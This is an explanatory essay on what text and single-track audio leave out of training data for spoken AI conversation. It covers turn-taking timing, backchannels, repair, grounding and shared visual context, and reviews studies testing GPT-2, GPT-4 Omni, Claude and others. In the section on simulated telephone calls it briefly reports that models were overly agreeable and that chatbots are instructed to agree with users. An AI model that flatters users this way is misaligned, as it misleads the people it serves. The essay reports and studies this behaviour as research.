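# What text and monologue leave out of the training data for spoken conversation with AI

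## What spoken conversation requires and what language models learn from

Spoken conversation with AI means talking to a machine that answers aloud, such as a phone assistant, a chatbot in voice mode, or an automated agent on a customer-service line. Most of these systems now use a language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next in a sequence from a very large collection of examples (a corpus). The corpus is mostly written text. Models that handle sound directly also learn from recordings, most of which have all the speakers on a single track.

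Voice systems have long tended to start answering when the caller pauses to think, stop talking when the caller says "mm-hm", and carry on past misunderstandings that a person would have caught. Some researchers attribute these faults to the training data, arguing that writing and monologue leave out most of what people do to keep a conversation going, so a model has little chance to learn it. Others blame designs that make the system wait for a finished input, or the later training that shapes how a model answers. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what people have to do from one second to the next in a conversation, and which of those things the training data records.

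### One exchange, timed

Suppose Mara and Joel are putting up a shelf. Mara holds a bracket against the wall and Joel sits by a tray of screws.

| Seconds | Mara | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–1.2 | "Could you pass me the" | |
| 1.2–1.9 | (silent, glances at the tray) | |
| 1.9–2.7 | "long screws" | |
| 2.7–4.2 | "so I can fix this side?" | "mm-hm" (2.8–3.1) |
| 4.2–4.4 | | |
| 4.4–5.0 | "No, the brass ones" (starts at 4.9, ends at 5.8) | "These ones?" (holds up a packet) |
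| 6.0–6.4 | | "Oh, right" (hands over another packet) |

A turn is a stretch of talk by one speaker before another takes over. Mara's first turn runs from 0.0 to 4.2 and includes a 0.7-second silence, which is a pause because it falls inside her turn. The 0.2-second silence before Joel's question is a gap because it falls between speakers. The pause is more than three times as long as the gap, and pauses are usually the longer of the two. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) cites measurements in which pauses were about 0.14 seconds longer than gaps on average. So the length of a silence is a poor guide to whether a turn has ended.

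Joel has better guides, including the words themselves. "Could you pass me the" is unfinished, but "Could you pass me the long screws" could be a whole request. The end of a unit that could be complete is a transition point, where a listener could properly start to speak. Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson built the standard account of turns on these points in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974). At each point, if the speaker has picked someone out, for example with a question, that person should start. Otherwise anyone may start, and if nobody does, the speaker may go on. Mara's first turn has two transition points, at 2.7 and 4.2.

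Listeners judge where a turn will end partly from how the speaker sounds. In one experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe, people pressed a button when they expected a recorded turn to end. They did about as well when the pitch was flattened but much worse when the words were masked, which suggests that listeners rely mostly on the words. But in a second experiment, researchers took the last word of a short question, with its higher pitch and drawn-out final syllable, and spliced it into the middle of a longer question in place of the same word. Listeners then often pressed too early, even though the wording of the longer question had not changed.

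Joel's "mm-hm" is a backchannel, a short signal from the listener that, like a nod, does not claim the turn. It is also an overlap, because he and Mara are speaking at once. A second overlap comes at 4.9, when Mara starts answering a tenth of a second before Joel finishes his question. Overlaps of both sorts are common and brief. In 38 hours of American telephone calls, Levinson and Torreira found that both people were speaking only 3.8 percent of the time, though 30 percent of speaker changes involved some overlap, with a median length of about 0.2 seconds. Of the 200 overlaps they examined by hand, 73 percent involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement.

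Suppose Joel had instead said "wait, it's slipping" at 2.8. That would have been a barge-in, an interruption meant to take the turn from the current speaker, and Mara should have stopped. Both cases start with a second voice in the middle of a turn, but they call for opposite responses. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most voice systems mistake a user's backchannel for a barge-in and stop talking, and calls this the failure users mention most.

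"These ones?" opens a repair, which is what speakers do to fix trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Joel has heard the request but isn't sure which screws Mara means, so he offers a candidate and she corrects it. People also repair their own talk, as Mara would have done with "the short, sorry, the long screws". In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted 2,053 requests for repair in 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, including one sign language, or about one every 1.4 minutes. Nearly all took one of three forms. A listener can signal trouble without saying what it is ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what was said ("Who?"), or propose an answer for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"), as Joel does. In every language, people tended to choose the most specific form they could, which takes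 the person asking a little more effort but saves the other person some.

All of this serves grounding, which means making sure that both parties have understood. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that a speaker has asked a question only once the listener gives evidence of understanding it well enough for the purpose at hand. The same applies to anything else a speaker presents. The evidence may be an acknowledgement, a next turn that fits, or continued attention. By this account, Mara's request succeeds only at about 6.0 seconds, when Joel says "Oh, right" and hands over the brass screws. His "mm-hm" three seconds earlier was premature.

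### Why listeners plan ahead

Joel's 0.2 seconds is close to the human norm. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some with many millions of speakers, and found that speakers of all ten avoid overlap and keep silences short. Each language's average gap between turns was within a quarter of a second of the overall average. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, that overall average was 0.21 seconds, and the languages ranged from about 0.01 seconds for Japanese to 0.47 for Danish.

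*From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022) used a larger sample, 674,223 changes of speaker in 24 languages, and found a shorter mean gap of 0.06 seconds. The earlier study timed answers to yes-or-no questions, while this one included every change of speaker between two people. Of those changes, 46 percent began in slight overlap, which counts as a negative gap. The most common gap is still between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. Signers show much the same typical gap, as *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* notes, so it is unlikely to be specific to speech.

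People cannot start speaking that fast without preparation. In laboratory tests they need about 0.6 seconds to begin naming a picture and about 1.5 seconds to begin a simple sentence describing a scene. Nor could Joel have prepared a reply and waited for silence. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a listener needs about 0.2 seconds to recognise a silence, because consonants such as "p" and "t" contain silences nearly that long, and another 0.35 seconds to choose between two prepared responses. That makes 0.55 seconds, but in the corpora they review, between 70 and 82 percent of changes of speaker happen in under half a second. Most replies therefore come too early to be reactions to silence.

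Listeners therefore start planning before the turn ends. Even two words take 0.7 or 0.8 seconds to prepare in the laboratory, so by that measure Joel began planning "These ones?" at about 3.6 seconds, before he had heard "this side". A quiz experiment gives more direct evidence. The experimenters put the decisive clue to each question either early or at the end, and recorded the players' brain activity. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue, even when much of the question was still to come.

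The head start may be smaller than it seems. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that naming a picture without any context is unlike answering a friend, and that many of the fast transitions in the corpora involve backchannels or turns that open with a filler such as "um". These need little planning. This reduces the puzzle but doesn't remove it, because the quiz players were giving real answers and still planned early.

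Delay also carries meaning. A gap of 0.7 seconds or more tends to precede an unwelcome reply, such as a refusal, and people interpret it that way. Levinson and Torreira quote a caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, says "probably not" himself.

### How models learn, and three kinds of voice system

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut the corpus into small pieces, each a few letters of text or a fraction of a second of sound. Given a sequence, the model assigns a probability to every piece that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for building speech models. Developers take a model already trained on text, attach a component that converts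 sound into a form the model can use, and train the two to work together. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o learned from text and audio together in one stage, which takes more data and computing power than most universities can obtain. Either way, a model learns to predict only what the sequence contains. If a transcript reads "Could you pass me the long screws" and doesn't mark the 0.7-second pause in the middle, the model can't learn to predict that pause from it.

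Post-training is the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. Developers give the model example answers to imitate, ask people to rate its answers, or compute a reward and strengthen the behaviour that earned it. For a text model, the typical example pairs a complete request with a complete reply. Voice models that listen while they speak need further training, and Lu and colleagues find that their developers have settled on a common sequence: text pretraining, then practice in turning speech into text, then text into speech, and finally training on two-sided dialogue, sometimes with rewards for handling the interaction well. The models mostly learn timing between speakers in that last step, where Lu and colleagues think the shortage of data is most limiting.

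*How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes three generations of OpenAI's own voice systems. In the first, a transcriber turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud. Each step waits for the one before it, so the delays add up, and transcription removes the user's tone and pacing. The system must also detect when the user has finished, which older systems often did with a timer that measured silence. On Mara's first turn, a half-second timer would go off at 1.7 seconds, in the middle of her pause, and the system would try to answer "Could you pass me the". If she hadn't paused there, the timer would have gone off half a second after her last word, when Joel was already talking.

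In the second generation, a single speech-to-speech model takes in and produces sound. It keeps much of what transcription throws away, and it responds faster. But it is still turn-based, meaning it takes in a finished input before producing its output, and it depends on a turn detector, a separate component that guesses when the user has finished speaking. Guessing too early cuts the user off, and guessing too late delays the reply. Detectors that use the words as well as the silence can wait when the user pauses after "pass me the". But even a perfect detector starts the speech-to-speech model only at 4.2, when Joel had already been planning for over half a second.

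The third generation is the full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, which the Paris laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses one possible design. Every 0.08 seconds, according to Lu and colleagues, Moshi predicts the next short segment of the user's audio and produces a segment of its own, which may be silence. No component has to signal the end of a turn. Mara's pause spans eight or nine steps, during which the model should stay silent, and a backchannel spans about four, during which it should make a sound while she talks. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in 2026, is also full-duplex.

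These generations have not replaced one another neatly. In 2018, Google demonstrated a chained system that booked tables and haircuts by telephone, and Lu and colleagues list several designs from 2025 and 2026 that keep a separate module for turn-taking because it is cheaper to build and easier to inspect. A full-duplex design makes a well-placed "mm-hm" possible, but the model still has to learn when to produce one.

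### Four things a corpus may lack

What a model can learn about Mara and Joel depends on how they were recorded. A corpus may lack sound, including pitch, loudness and drawn-out syllables. It may lack a second party, as a lecture or an audiobook does. It may not show when each speaker made each sound. It may also lack the shared setting, the things both people can see, point at and pick up. These four gaps are largely independent, and most records have more than one. Clark and Brennan drew similar distinctions among media when they asked how grounding differs between, for example, a letter and a telephone call.

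| Record | Sound | Second party | Timing for each speaker | Shared setting | What remains of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | No | Imagined by one writer | No | As far as the writer describes it | A request, a question and an answer, tidied up |
| Chat log | No | Yes | Only when each message arrived | No | Finished messages, with no pause or overlap |
| Subtitle file | No | Yes, often without names | For captions, not for speakers | No | The main words at rough times, perhaps without "mm-hm" |
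| Podcast on one track | Yes | Yes | Blurred wherever both speak | No | Everything audible, with the overlaps fused |
| Two-channel call | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Every sound and silence, each with its owner |
| Video of the task | Yes | Yes | Only with a microphone for each person | Yes | The packets and the glance as well |

A chat log records more of conversation than a novel does, because it involves a second person who could misunderstand. It also includes some repair. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, examined 3,750 discussions on that site and found at least one request for repair in 58 percent of them. But about 45 percent of the requests got no reply, so the log often contains a request for repair without the repair itself. The log also leaves out the repairs that writers make to their own words, because people edit a comment before they post it.

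The difference between the podcast and the two-channel call matters a good deal for a full-duplex model. On the podcast's single track, the "mm-hm" at 2.8 is mixed into the sound of "so I can fix this side". Software can try to work out who spoke when, but it has to separate the voices where they overlap. A two-channel recording keeps each speaker on a separate, time-aligned track, so a developer can train the model to produce Joel's track while listening to Mara's. Lu and colleagues claim that no other type of data directly teaches full-duplex behaviour.

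Even with two clean tracks, a listener can't tell what "these ones" are. People also adapt to the phone. Levinson and Torreira report that phone callers change speakers faster and overlap more often than people talking face to face. On the phone, Mara and Joel would have had to describe the screws. *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) reports that pairs doing a physical task communicate more easily and perform better when both can see the workspace. A video captures that view, including the packet Joel holds up and the correction it prompts. But if the camera has only one microphone, it mixes the two voices together, as the podcast does.

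## The view that models learn too much from writing and too little from talk

The complaint that writing leaves out most of conversation is older than language models, and linguists first made it about their own field. Linell (2005), in *The Written Language Bias in Linguistics*, argues that linguists routinely call speech the primary form of language but analyse it with theories and methods better suited to writing. Linell had already made this argument in 1982, and a later author, Taylor, called the same habit "scriptism", meaning the influence of writing on how people think about speech. Newcomers to linguistics can have the habit too. Rodriguez Louro (2026), in *In a world of AI text, speech still reigns supreme*, describes a first linguistics lecture at which the lecturer asked where language comes from and the answer that came to mind was "books".

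The bias affects what linguists count as language. A linguist who takes the complete sentence as the basic unit will tend to treat Joel's "mm-hm" as noise and "These ones?" as a fragment. Linell contrasts two starting points. One is a system of words and structures, which people then use in conversation. The other is what people do together in conversation, from which linguists later abstract the system. If linguists start from conversation, "mm-hm" is as much a part of language as a noun is.

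Davidson argues in *Writing* that some of Linell's worries about distortion are answered by the idea that writing turns the elements of language into things people can notice and examine. That may well be true for linguistics, but people who build language models have a more practical problem. Writing gives a model a very good record of words and grammar, and nobody in this dispute proposes doing without it. The critics argue that it gives a poor record of how two people coordinate, and that a model has nowhere else to learn this.

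### What the written record omits

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld made the same complaint about language technology. Their timing figures came from 24 languages, but the whole collection covers informal conversation in 63 languages from 26 families. It contains more than 800 hours of talk by over 11,000 people, divided into about 1.6 million turns.

They first compared words. In a sample of 55,000 turns and sentences, the forms most typical of English talk were interjections such as "hm", "uhhuh", "um", "yeah" and "okay", which people use to keep a conversation moving and to check that they understand each other. These words are scarce in writing, but the writing in this comparison was edited American prose from the early 1960s. A modern web corpus includes forums and comment threads, where "yeah" and "okay" are common, so the difference between talk and a current model's training data must be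 smaller. It probably remains large for "uhhuh", which people rarely type.

They then looked at whole turns. Of about 1.5 million utterances, 28 percent occurred more than once in the collection and 21 percent occurred more than 20 times. Many of these are short signals such as "m-hm", "huh?" and "oh", but a third of the recurring forms have several words, like the Hungarian *nem tudom* ("I dunno"). So a good part of conversation consists of ready-made turns with specific functions. Ordinary text processing can easily lose these turns, since some pipelines delete very common words before analysis on the theory that such words carry little meaning.

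Dingemanse and Liesenfeld give an example of this thinking in the design of a voice system. In a 2019 user study, a voice agent responded to every utterance it detected, including the user's backchannels. Users could no longer tell when it had finished, and they and the agent talked over each other more. The study's designers suggested filtering interjections out of the user's speech, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld compare to removing all pedestrian crossings because self-driving cars keep hitting people. Listeners say "mhm" to show that they are following and "huh?" to show that they aren't, so a system that filters out both loses its best evidence of whether the user understands.

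The right number of backchannels also depends on the language. In 100 randomly chosen 80-second stretches of Korean conversation, the most common backchannel, *eung*, made up 21 percent of turns, while "mhm" made up 8 or 9 percent in an English sample of the same size. Nearly three quarters of the Korean ones overlapped the other person's speech, compared with 39 percent of the English ones. A voice agent that learned when to backchannel from American conversations would seem unusually quiet to Korean speakers.

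Dingemanse and Liesenfeld therefore ask developers to start from recordings of informal in-person conversation, to represent the timing and order of turns as well as the words, and to allow for differences between languages. They concede that such recordings are few. An hour of lively conversation contains too little text to train a language model, and their entire collection has 9.3 million words, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining. But they argue that an hour still contains thousands of turns, with their timing, which makes it a good source of facts about how conversation works. Designers could use those facts without training a model on the recordings. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld did not train a model themselves, so they did not test how much one would gain from such recordings.

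Schneier and Palmer (2026) made a version of the argument for a general audience in *AI learns language from skewed sources*, published in *The Guardian* in April 2026. They point out that language models learn from writing and from the scripted speech of film and television, but have minimal access to unscripted conversation, which is most of what people say. They compare this to the way surviving documents mislead historians. Cicero wrote a tenth of all surviving Latin, and his work contains 70 percent of the surviving Roman uses of the word "republic", so Romans in general can seem more attached to the republic than they were. Scripts are skewed too, with police dramas making up a quarter of prime-time television.

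There is some direct evidence that skewed training data produces skewed behaviour. *Can language models trained on written monologue learn to predict spoken dialogue?*, by Umair, Mertens and colleagues, describes a 2024 study in which Pilán and others compared film subtitles with natural conversation. Listeners in the subtitles gave less feedback than real listeners do, and more of it was negative. When two conversational agents trained on subtitles talked to each other, their feedback matched the subtitles in both respects. The result is narrow, but it is what the critics would predict.

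The main example in *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* is less convincing. When told "I hate Beth!", ChatGPT affirms the feeling, offers to listen and asks what is going on, at greater length than anyone would in person. The essay attributes this to training on writing. But people in novels and message threads often answer such a remark with "Why, what did she do?", and rarely with anything like ChatGPT's reply. Post-training is at least as likely a source. Schneier and Palmer themselves say that many chatbots are instructed to agree with the user, an explanation that doesn't depend on a shortage of recorded talk.

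### Who is speaking, and when a listener could start

A stricter test is to give some conversation to a model that learned from writing and see whether it makes the same predictions as people. Umair and colleagues did this for one basic skill, which is using the speaker's identity to predict what comes next.

Their test items came from an earlier experiment with human listeners. Each began with a question or remark such as "Why'd you turn off the AC?", followed by a two-syllable second turn. "Sam did" makes sense if the other person says it. "I'm hot" makes sense if the questioner keeps talking, but is odd from the person who turned off the AC. The experimenters could therefore keep the words the same and change only the voice. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated the second turn's plausibility at an average of 5.12 when the right person said it and 3.83 when the wrong person did. Replies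 that suited neither speaker, such as "Sounds nice", got 2.11. Listeners also pressed a button when they expected the second turn to end, and timed this better when the right person was speaking.

A language model can't press a button, so Umair and colleagues measured surprisal, which is how unexpected a word is given everything before it. The formula is the negative logarithm of the word's probability:

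surprisal = −log P(word, given the words so far)

The surprisal of a turn is the sum of the surprisals of its words. Suppose that after the question about the AC, with the other person now speaking, a model gives "Sam" a probability of 1/64 and then gives "did" a probability of 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the surprisals are 6 and 1, so "Sam did" scores 7. If the transcript instead shows that the person who asked the question is still speaking, the probability of "Sam" ought to fall, perhaps to 1/256, because people seldom answer their own questions. The surprisal of "Sam" then rises to 8 and, with "did" still at 1/2, the total rises to 9. The difference of two means that the model gives the turn a quarter of the probability it had when the other person was speaking.

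The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Umair and colleagues fine-tuned it by continuing its training on transcripts of either 5 or 28 conversations between pairs of American students. Each conversation lasted about 25 minutes, and the larger set came to about 170,000 words. They also fine-tuned TurnGPT, a variant of GPT-2 that attaches the speaker's identity to every word.

They conclude that the tuned models did not use the speaker's identity as people do, though one result looked human. When the speaker changed, GPT-2 tuned on 28 conversations gave plausible second turns a lower surprisal than implausible ones, as people would. When the same speaker continued, the difference ran the other way, though the evidence for that was weak. But each of these comparisons sets one group of phrases against another. The same four averages are easier to interpret with the wording held constant:

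| Second turn | Who would plausibly say it | Surprisal if the first speaker continues | Surprisal if the other person speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like "I'm hot" | First speaker | 26.88 | 25.97 |
| Like "Sam did" | Other person | 25.81 | 24.82 |

Both kinds of turn are about one point less surprising to GPT-2 when the other person speaks. If GPT-2 had used the speaker's identity as people do, the lower number would be on the left in the first row and on the right in the second. GPT-2 had apparently learned that speakers tend to alternate, but almost nothing about who would say what. Umair and colleagues suggest this may be because about 80 percent of successive turns in the training transcripts changed speaker, while only half did in the test.

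Although TurnGPT had the speaker's identity attached to each word, it separated plausible from implausible turns less sharply than GPT-2 did. People also pressed the button slightly earlier, rather than later, for turns with higher TurnGPT surprisal. Umair and colleagues then tested the surprisal of the turn's ending, which is closer to what the listeners were judging, and found no relation to the timings.

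Learning from writing probably doesn't explain this failure. Novels and plays name the speaker of nearly every line, and anyone who has read a few could work out who is likely to say "I'm hot". The kind of text GPT-2 learned from contained this information, but GPT-2 was probably too small to make much use of it. Umair and colleagues defend their choice of model by citing work in which larger models fitted some human data worse. They also needed exact word probabilities, which companies often don't release for their best models. Both are fair reasons for starting with GPT-2, but they don't make a result from a 2019 model a guide to models several generations later.

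The second experiment, by some of the same researchers, tested a much stronger model on a skill more closely related to the everyday faults of voice systems. *Large Language Models Know What To Say But Not When To Speak* (Umair, Sarathy and de Ruiter, 2024) examined whether models could find the transition points inside a turn. In the shelf example, one came after "long screws", where Mara could have stopped but went on. Such points are hard to study because often nobody else starts speaking at them, so a recording doesn't show where they are.

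To locate transition points, the researchers chose 55 turns from recorded student conversations, averaging about half a minute each, and had 118 people say "hmm" or "yes" wherever they felt a response was possible. About 59 people heard each turn. If more than 30 percent of them responded in the same interval between two words, that interval counted as a transition point. The models then received the same turns as text, one word at a time, and had to decide after each word whether a listener could speak there. One version of their prompt resembled the instructions given to the listeners, and the other added some theory about turn-taking.

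The best model was GPT-4 Omni, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Averaged over both sets of instructions, about 14 percent of the places it marked were ones the listeners had agreed on (its precision), and it found about 17 percent of the listeners' places (its recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.15 out of a possible 1. Some of the smaller models marked almost everything. One version of Microsoft's Phi-3 found 92 percent of the transition points in one condition, but only 3 percent of its marks were right, which must be close to what a program would score by marking every word. GPT-4 Omni's precision was about four times better, though most of its marks were still wrong.

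That score is poor partly because near misses counted as errors. A model had to choose the exact interval between two words, even though people's own responses are scattered around a transition point. The researchers also calculated a more forgiving measure of agreement, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Omni did better on this measure but still reached only 0.26 at the places the listeners had agreed on.

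The larger difficulty is that the listeners heard voices, while the models were given only the words. The researchers justify this with evidence that people can predict the end of a turn from words alone. But the splicing experiment that Levinson and Torreira describe showed that listeners also use pitch and drawn-out syllables, which GPT-4 Omni did not have. It also had to give an explicit verdict in response to instructions, with no training on the task, and the wording of such instructions can affect a model's answers. The researchers acknowledge this and list better prompts, more speech in pretraining and tuning on dialogue as possible remedies, without deciding between them.

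### Hesitation, feedback and imitation

If the problem is too little talk in the training data, adding some should help. Silem, Fleig and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Spoken Language Features in Conversational Models*, measured how much it helps. They tuned GPT-2 on English video calls, from a corpus of 1,656 conversations, and a French counterpart on 30 face-to-face conversations. Before and after tuning, they gave each model the first seven turns of a conversation and let it continue.

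They counted three things in the output: repeated words, filled pauses such as "um" or the French *euh*, and turns consisting only of feedback such as "yeah". They also checked whether the first two came in the right places, because people hesitate and repeat themselves more around some kinds of words than others. For this they compared the word categories in the model's output with those in human speech. The comparison uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which they convert into a score between 0 and 1:

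score = exp(−Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)])

P(x) is the share of the model's hesitations that follow a word of category x, and Q(x) is the corresponding share in human speech. If people put half their "um"s after pronouns and half after conjunctions, a model that did the same would score 1. A model that put 90 percent after pronouns and 10 percent after conjunctions would have a divergence of 0.37 and a score of 0.69.

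The models placed filled pauses much better after tuning. The French model's score rose from 0.25 to 0.80 and the English model's from 0.45 to 0.67, measured against separate collections of human conversation that the models had not been trained on. Tuning also cut repetitions from 12 percent of the words in the English model's output to 1.2 percent, almost the same as in human speech. Most of the earlier repetitions came from the model getting stuck in loops, as small models often do. These results are encouraging for the critics, especially the French one, which took only 30 conversations.

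Tuning raised both models' rate of feedback well above the rate in the conversations they were tuned on. The French model produced feedback in 3 percent of turns before tuning and 42 percent after, compared with 21 percent in its tuning conversations. The English model went from 13 to 36 percent, compared with 24 percent in its tuning conversations. Before tuning, the English model was already close to the human rate in telephone calls, which was 11 percent. Seven turns of real talk at the start were apparently enough for a model trained on writing to produce feedback about as often as people do. Silem and colleagues call their models outdated and plan to repeat the work with larger ones.

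Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, tested stronger models without tuning them. They took 200 calls from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations between people who had mostly never met, and asked four models to write similar ones. Each imitation had the same topic as a real call and speakers of the same age, gender and education. GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 each produced two sets under different instructions, writing both callers' turns one at a time. The two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, couldn't follow that procedure and wrote each conversation in one go.

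| Source | Words per turn | Similarity of meaning between successive turns | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human calls | 14 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 53–56 | 0.78–0.80 | 0–0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 78–84 | 0.83–0.84 | 0–0.14 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.57 | About 0 |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.62 | About 0 |

The similarity figures cover the first five pairs of turns after the topic came up. Over the next five pairs, similarity rose for GPT-4 and Claude and fell slightly for the humans. This is the over-imitation that the press reported. The speakers in the GPT-4 conversations were also extremely agreeable. Under the simplest instructions, they began 24 percent of their turns with "absolutely".

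For their other main finding, Mayor and colleagues counted "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh", though Neuroscience News' *Why AI Conversations Still Sound Fake* describes the finding as misuse of filler words such as "so", "well" and "like". Telling the models to use the counted words somewhat changed how often they used them but did little to improve how well they used them. In one set of Claude's conversations, 77 percent of turns began with "oh". When a model did write "uh-huh", it often continued into a full turn, whereas a person usually says it and stops. "Okay" appeared in 83 percent of the human closings, where it helps both callers agree that they are finished, but in almost none of the models' closings.

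Given enough text, readers could tell real calls from imitations. In excerpts of at least 400 words, they judged 64 percent of the real calls and 29 percent of the imitations to be human. With only four turns, the figures were 44 and 38 percent, too close to tell the two apart reliably. Ordinary talk looks strange when transcribed, even to people who talk that way, and readers took most openings of real calls to be machine-written.

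The over-imitation is poor evidence for the written-data explanation, because all four models learned mainly from text, yet Vicuna matched the human level of similarity exactly and Wayfarer came close. Something else must separate them from GPT-4 and Claude. It could be the later training, since developers tune commercial assistants heavily to be helpful and agreeable. Mayor and colleagues say that this tendency may have causes unrelated to a lack of recorded speech. The procedure could also be responsible, since a model that writes one turn at a time, with the whole conversation as input, may treat each turn as a question to answer fully. Playing both callers probably adds to the effect, because the model is then imitating its own style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) raises a similar concern about an earlier study of GPT-4o in which both parties were machines.

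The missing "uh-huh" fits the critics' account much better. It was rare or absent in every set, even those from Vicuna and Wayfarer, which had specific instructions to include it. No difference in procedure or later training brought it close to the human rate.

### Whether more talk would have helped

Researchers would need to compare two models that differ only in how much conversation was in their pretraining data to show that a shortage of talk causes these failures. None of these experiments made that comparison. All the models tested were pretrained on writing, and tuning them on transcripts afterwards is a weak substitute for training on talk from the beginning. Umair, Mertens and colleagues think pretraining on natural spoken dialogue would be the most principled remedy, but they note that there is several orders of magnitude less transcribed dialogue than written monologue.

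Transcripts are also an odd remedy for the problem the critics describe, because they normally leave out timing. Joel's "mm-hm" would usually get its own line between two pieces of Mara's turn. A model tuned on such lines can learn which words listeners use and roughly how often, but not when they say them. This may partly explain why the models of Silem and colleagues produced so much feedback, since a backchannel looks like any other turn on the page. Recordings keep the timing, so they might help a lot even if transcripts help only a little.

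Umair, Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Nguyen and others that learned only from spoken dialogue. It reproduced silences and laughter, but what it said often didn't make sense, probably because a few thousand hours of conversation contain far fewer facts and sentences than the web does. Text models of the same period made more sense but lacked the timing of conversation, so a developer who wants both has to combine recordings with text.

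Mayor and colleagues doubt that even a large supply of recorded talk would be enough, and they use turn length as their example. People keep turns short because planning a long one while speaking is hard and because the listener is reacting all the time. Neither reason applies to a model. They argue that a model would have to predict where a listener might come in to produce turns of natural length, and GPT-4 Omni did badly at that. But their own results count against this argument, because Vicuna and Wayfarer wrote turns only three to five words longer than the human average, with no listener and no difficulty in planning. Models may be able to copy short turns easily even if the reasons people keep them short are complicated.

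The age of the evidence limits both sides. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and GPT-4 Omni and Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 2024. All three worked from text in these experiments, even where the model could also process sound. Full-duplex models such as GPT-Live learn from audio as well, and a test of surprisal on transcripts is weak evidence of how they handle a pause. The critics' case remains strongest for the backchannel and its timing, which writing hardly records. It is much weaker for long-winded or flattering replies, since some models that learned from the same kind of text avoid them.

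## The view that models lack recordings of people acting together in a shared place

Even a perfect two-channel recording of Mara and Joel would not show the screws. Some researchers think this gap matters more than the missing "mm-hm". They argue that people mostly talk to do something together, and that they look, point and pick things up as they talk. If so, adding more telephone calls to the training data might improve a model's timing but would teach it little about what the talk is for.

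### Why people need something to talk about

*The limitations of large language models for understanding human language and cognition* makes the broadest case for this view. It lists turn-taking, gesture, repair and common ground (what speakers know and take each other to know) as essential parts of language that models can't get from text. The objection also applies to models that learn from captioned pictures, because matching an image to a sentence involves no second person and the output is still "broadcast transmission" rather than one side of an exchange.

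The best evidence in the paper that the missing material is useful comes from children, who learn to talk from between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-thousandth of the words that a large language model needs. The paper suggests that children may make up the difference from everything else they see, hear and do, but nobody has measured how much information that adds. Video also matters because it can record signed conversation. No sign language has a widely used written form, so text corpora contain no signed conversation, and neither do audio corpora.

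The paper criticizes cognitive scientists who treat language models as evidence about the human mind. It compares this to studying a hot-air balloon to find out how birds fly. But a balloon does fly, and a company that builds voice agents may be satisfied with a machine that works, which need not learn to cooperate from the same material as a child.

*The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (Skantze and Doğruöz, 2023) bears more directly on what to record. Developers who wanted a chatbot that could talk about anything usually told testers to "just chat", expecting fewer instructions to produce more varied conversations. Skantze and Doğruöz had checked this on published chats with Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. They sorted the chats into 39 kinds of conversation, such as gossip, making plans and breaking bad news, which other researchers had drawn from students' diaries. Almost all the chats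 were small talk, as were the comparison chats between Google employees, whom the company had paired at random and asked to talk about anything. The lack of variety therefore came mainly from the setting rather than the chatbot.

They explain this by common ground. Strangers with no shared purpose, place or history can assume very little shared knowledge, so they keep to things that anyone could say to anyone. People who share a task can leave more unsaid and still be understood, which is why Mara can ask for "that one".

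The open setting also hid a weakness in the chatbots. Raters had judged Blender, another chatbot of the time, to be about as good as the people in the Meena comparison, but it did much worse than a person when a tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars. Results from 2020 chatbots don't show what current models can discuss, but the finding about people still matters to anyone who commissions recordings, because thousands of hours of strangers chatting may contain a lot of "mm-hm" and very little planning, correcting or asking for help.

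### What "that one" means

Suppose four packets of screws, A to D, lie in a row on Joel's tray. Mara has both hands on the bracket. She glances at the right-hand end of the row, where C and D are, and says, "Pass me that one." Joel lifts C and asks, "This?" Mara says, "No, the one next to it," and Joel hands her D.

| What the listener has to go on | Packets that "the one next to it" could mean |
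|---|---|
| The words | A, B, C or D |
| The words, and which packet Joel lifted | B or D |
| The words, the lifted packet and Mara's glance | D |

A phone recording contains only what is in the top row. A model could learn from it that people say "the one next to it" after "no", but it could not connect the phrase with a packet.

A speaker's gaze narrows down what they are talking about and, in a group, shows whom they are talking to. Gestures can stand in for words. Joel's "This?" makes sense only because he has the packet in his hand. From enough examples, a model that controls a robot could learn to ask a question by holding something up, which is often quicker than describing it. How objects move shows whether the two people understood each other. When Mara takes D and starts using it, she confirms that Joel chose correctly, and a developer could use that outcome as a training signal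 without paying anyone to label it.

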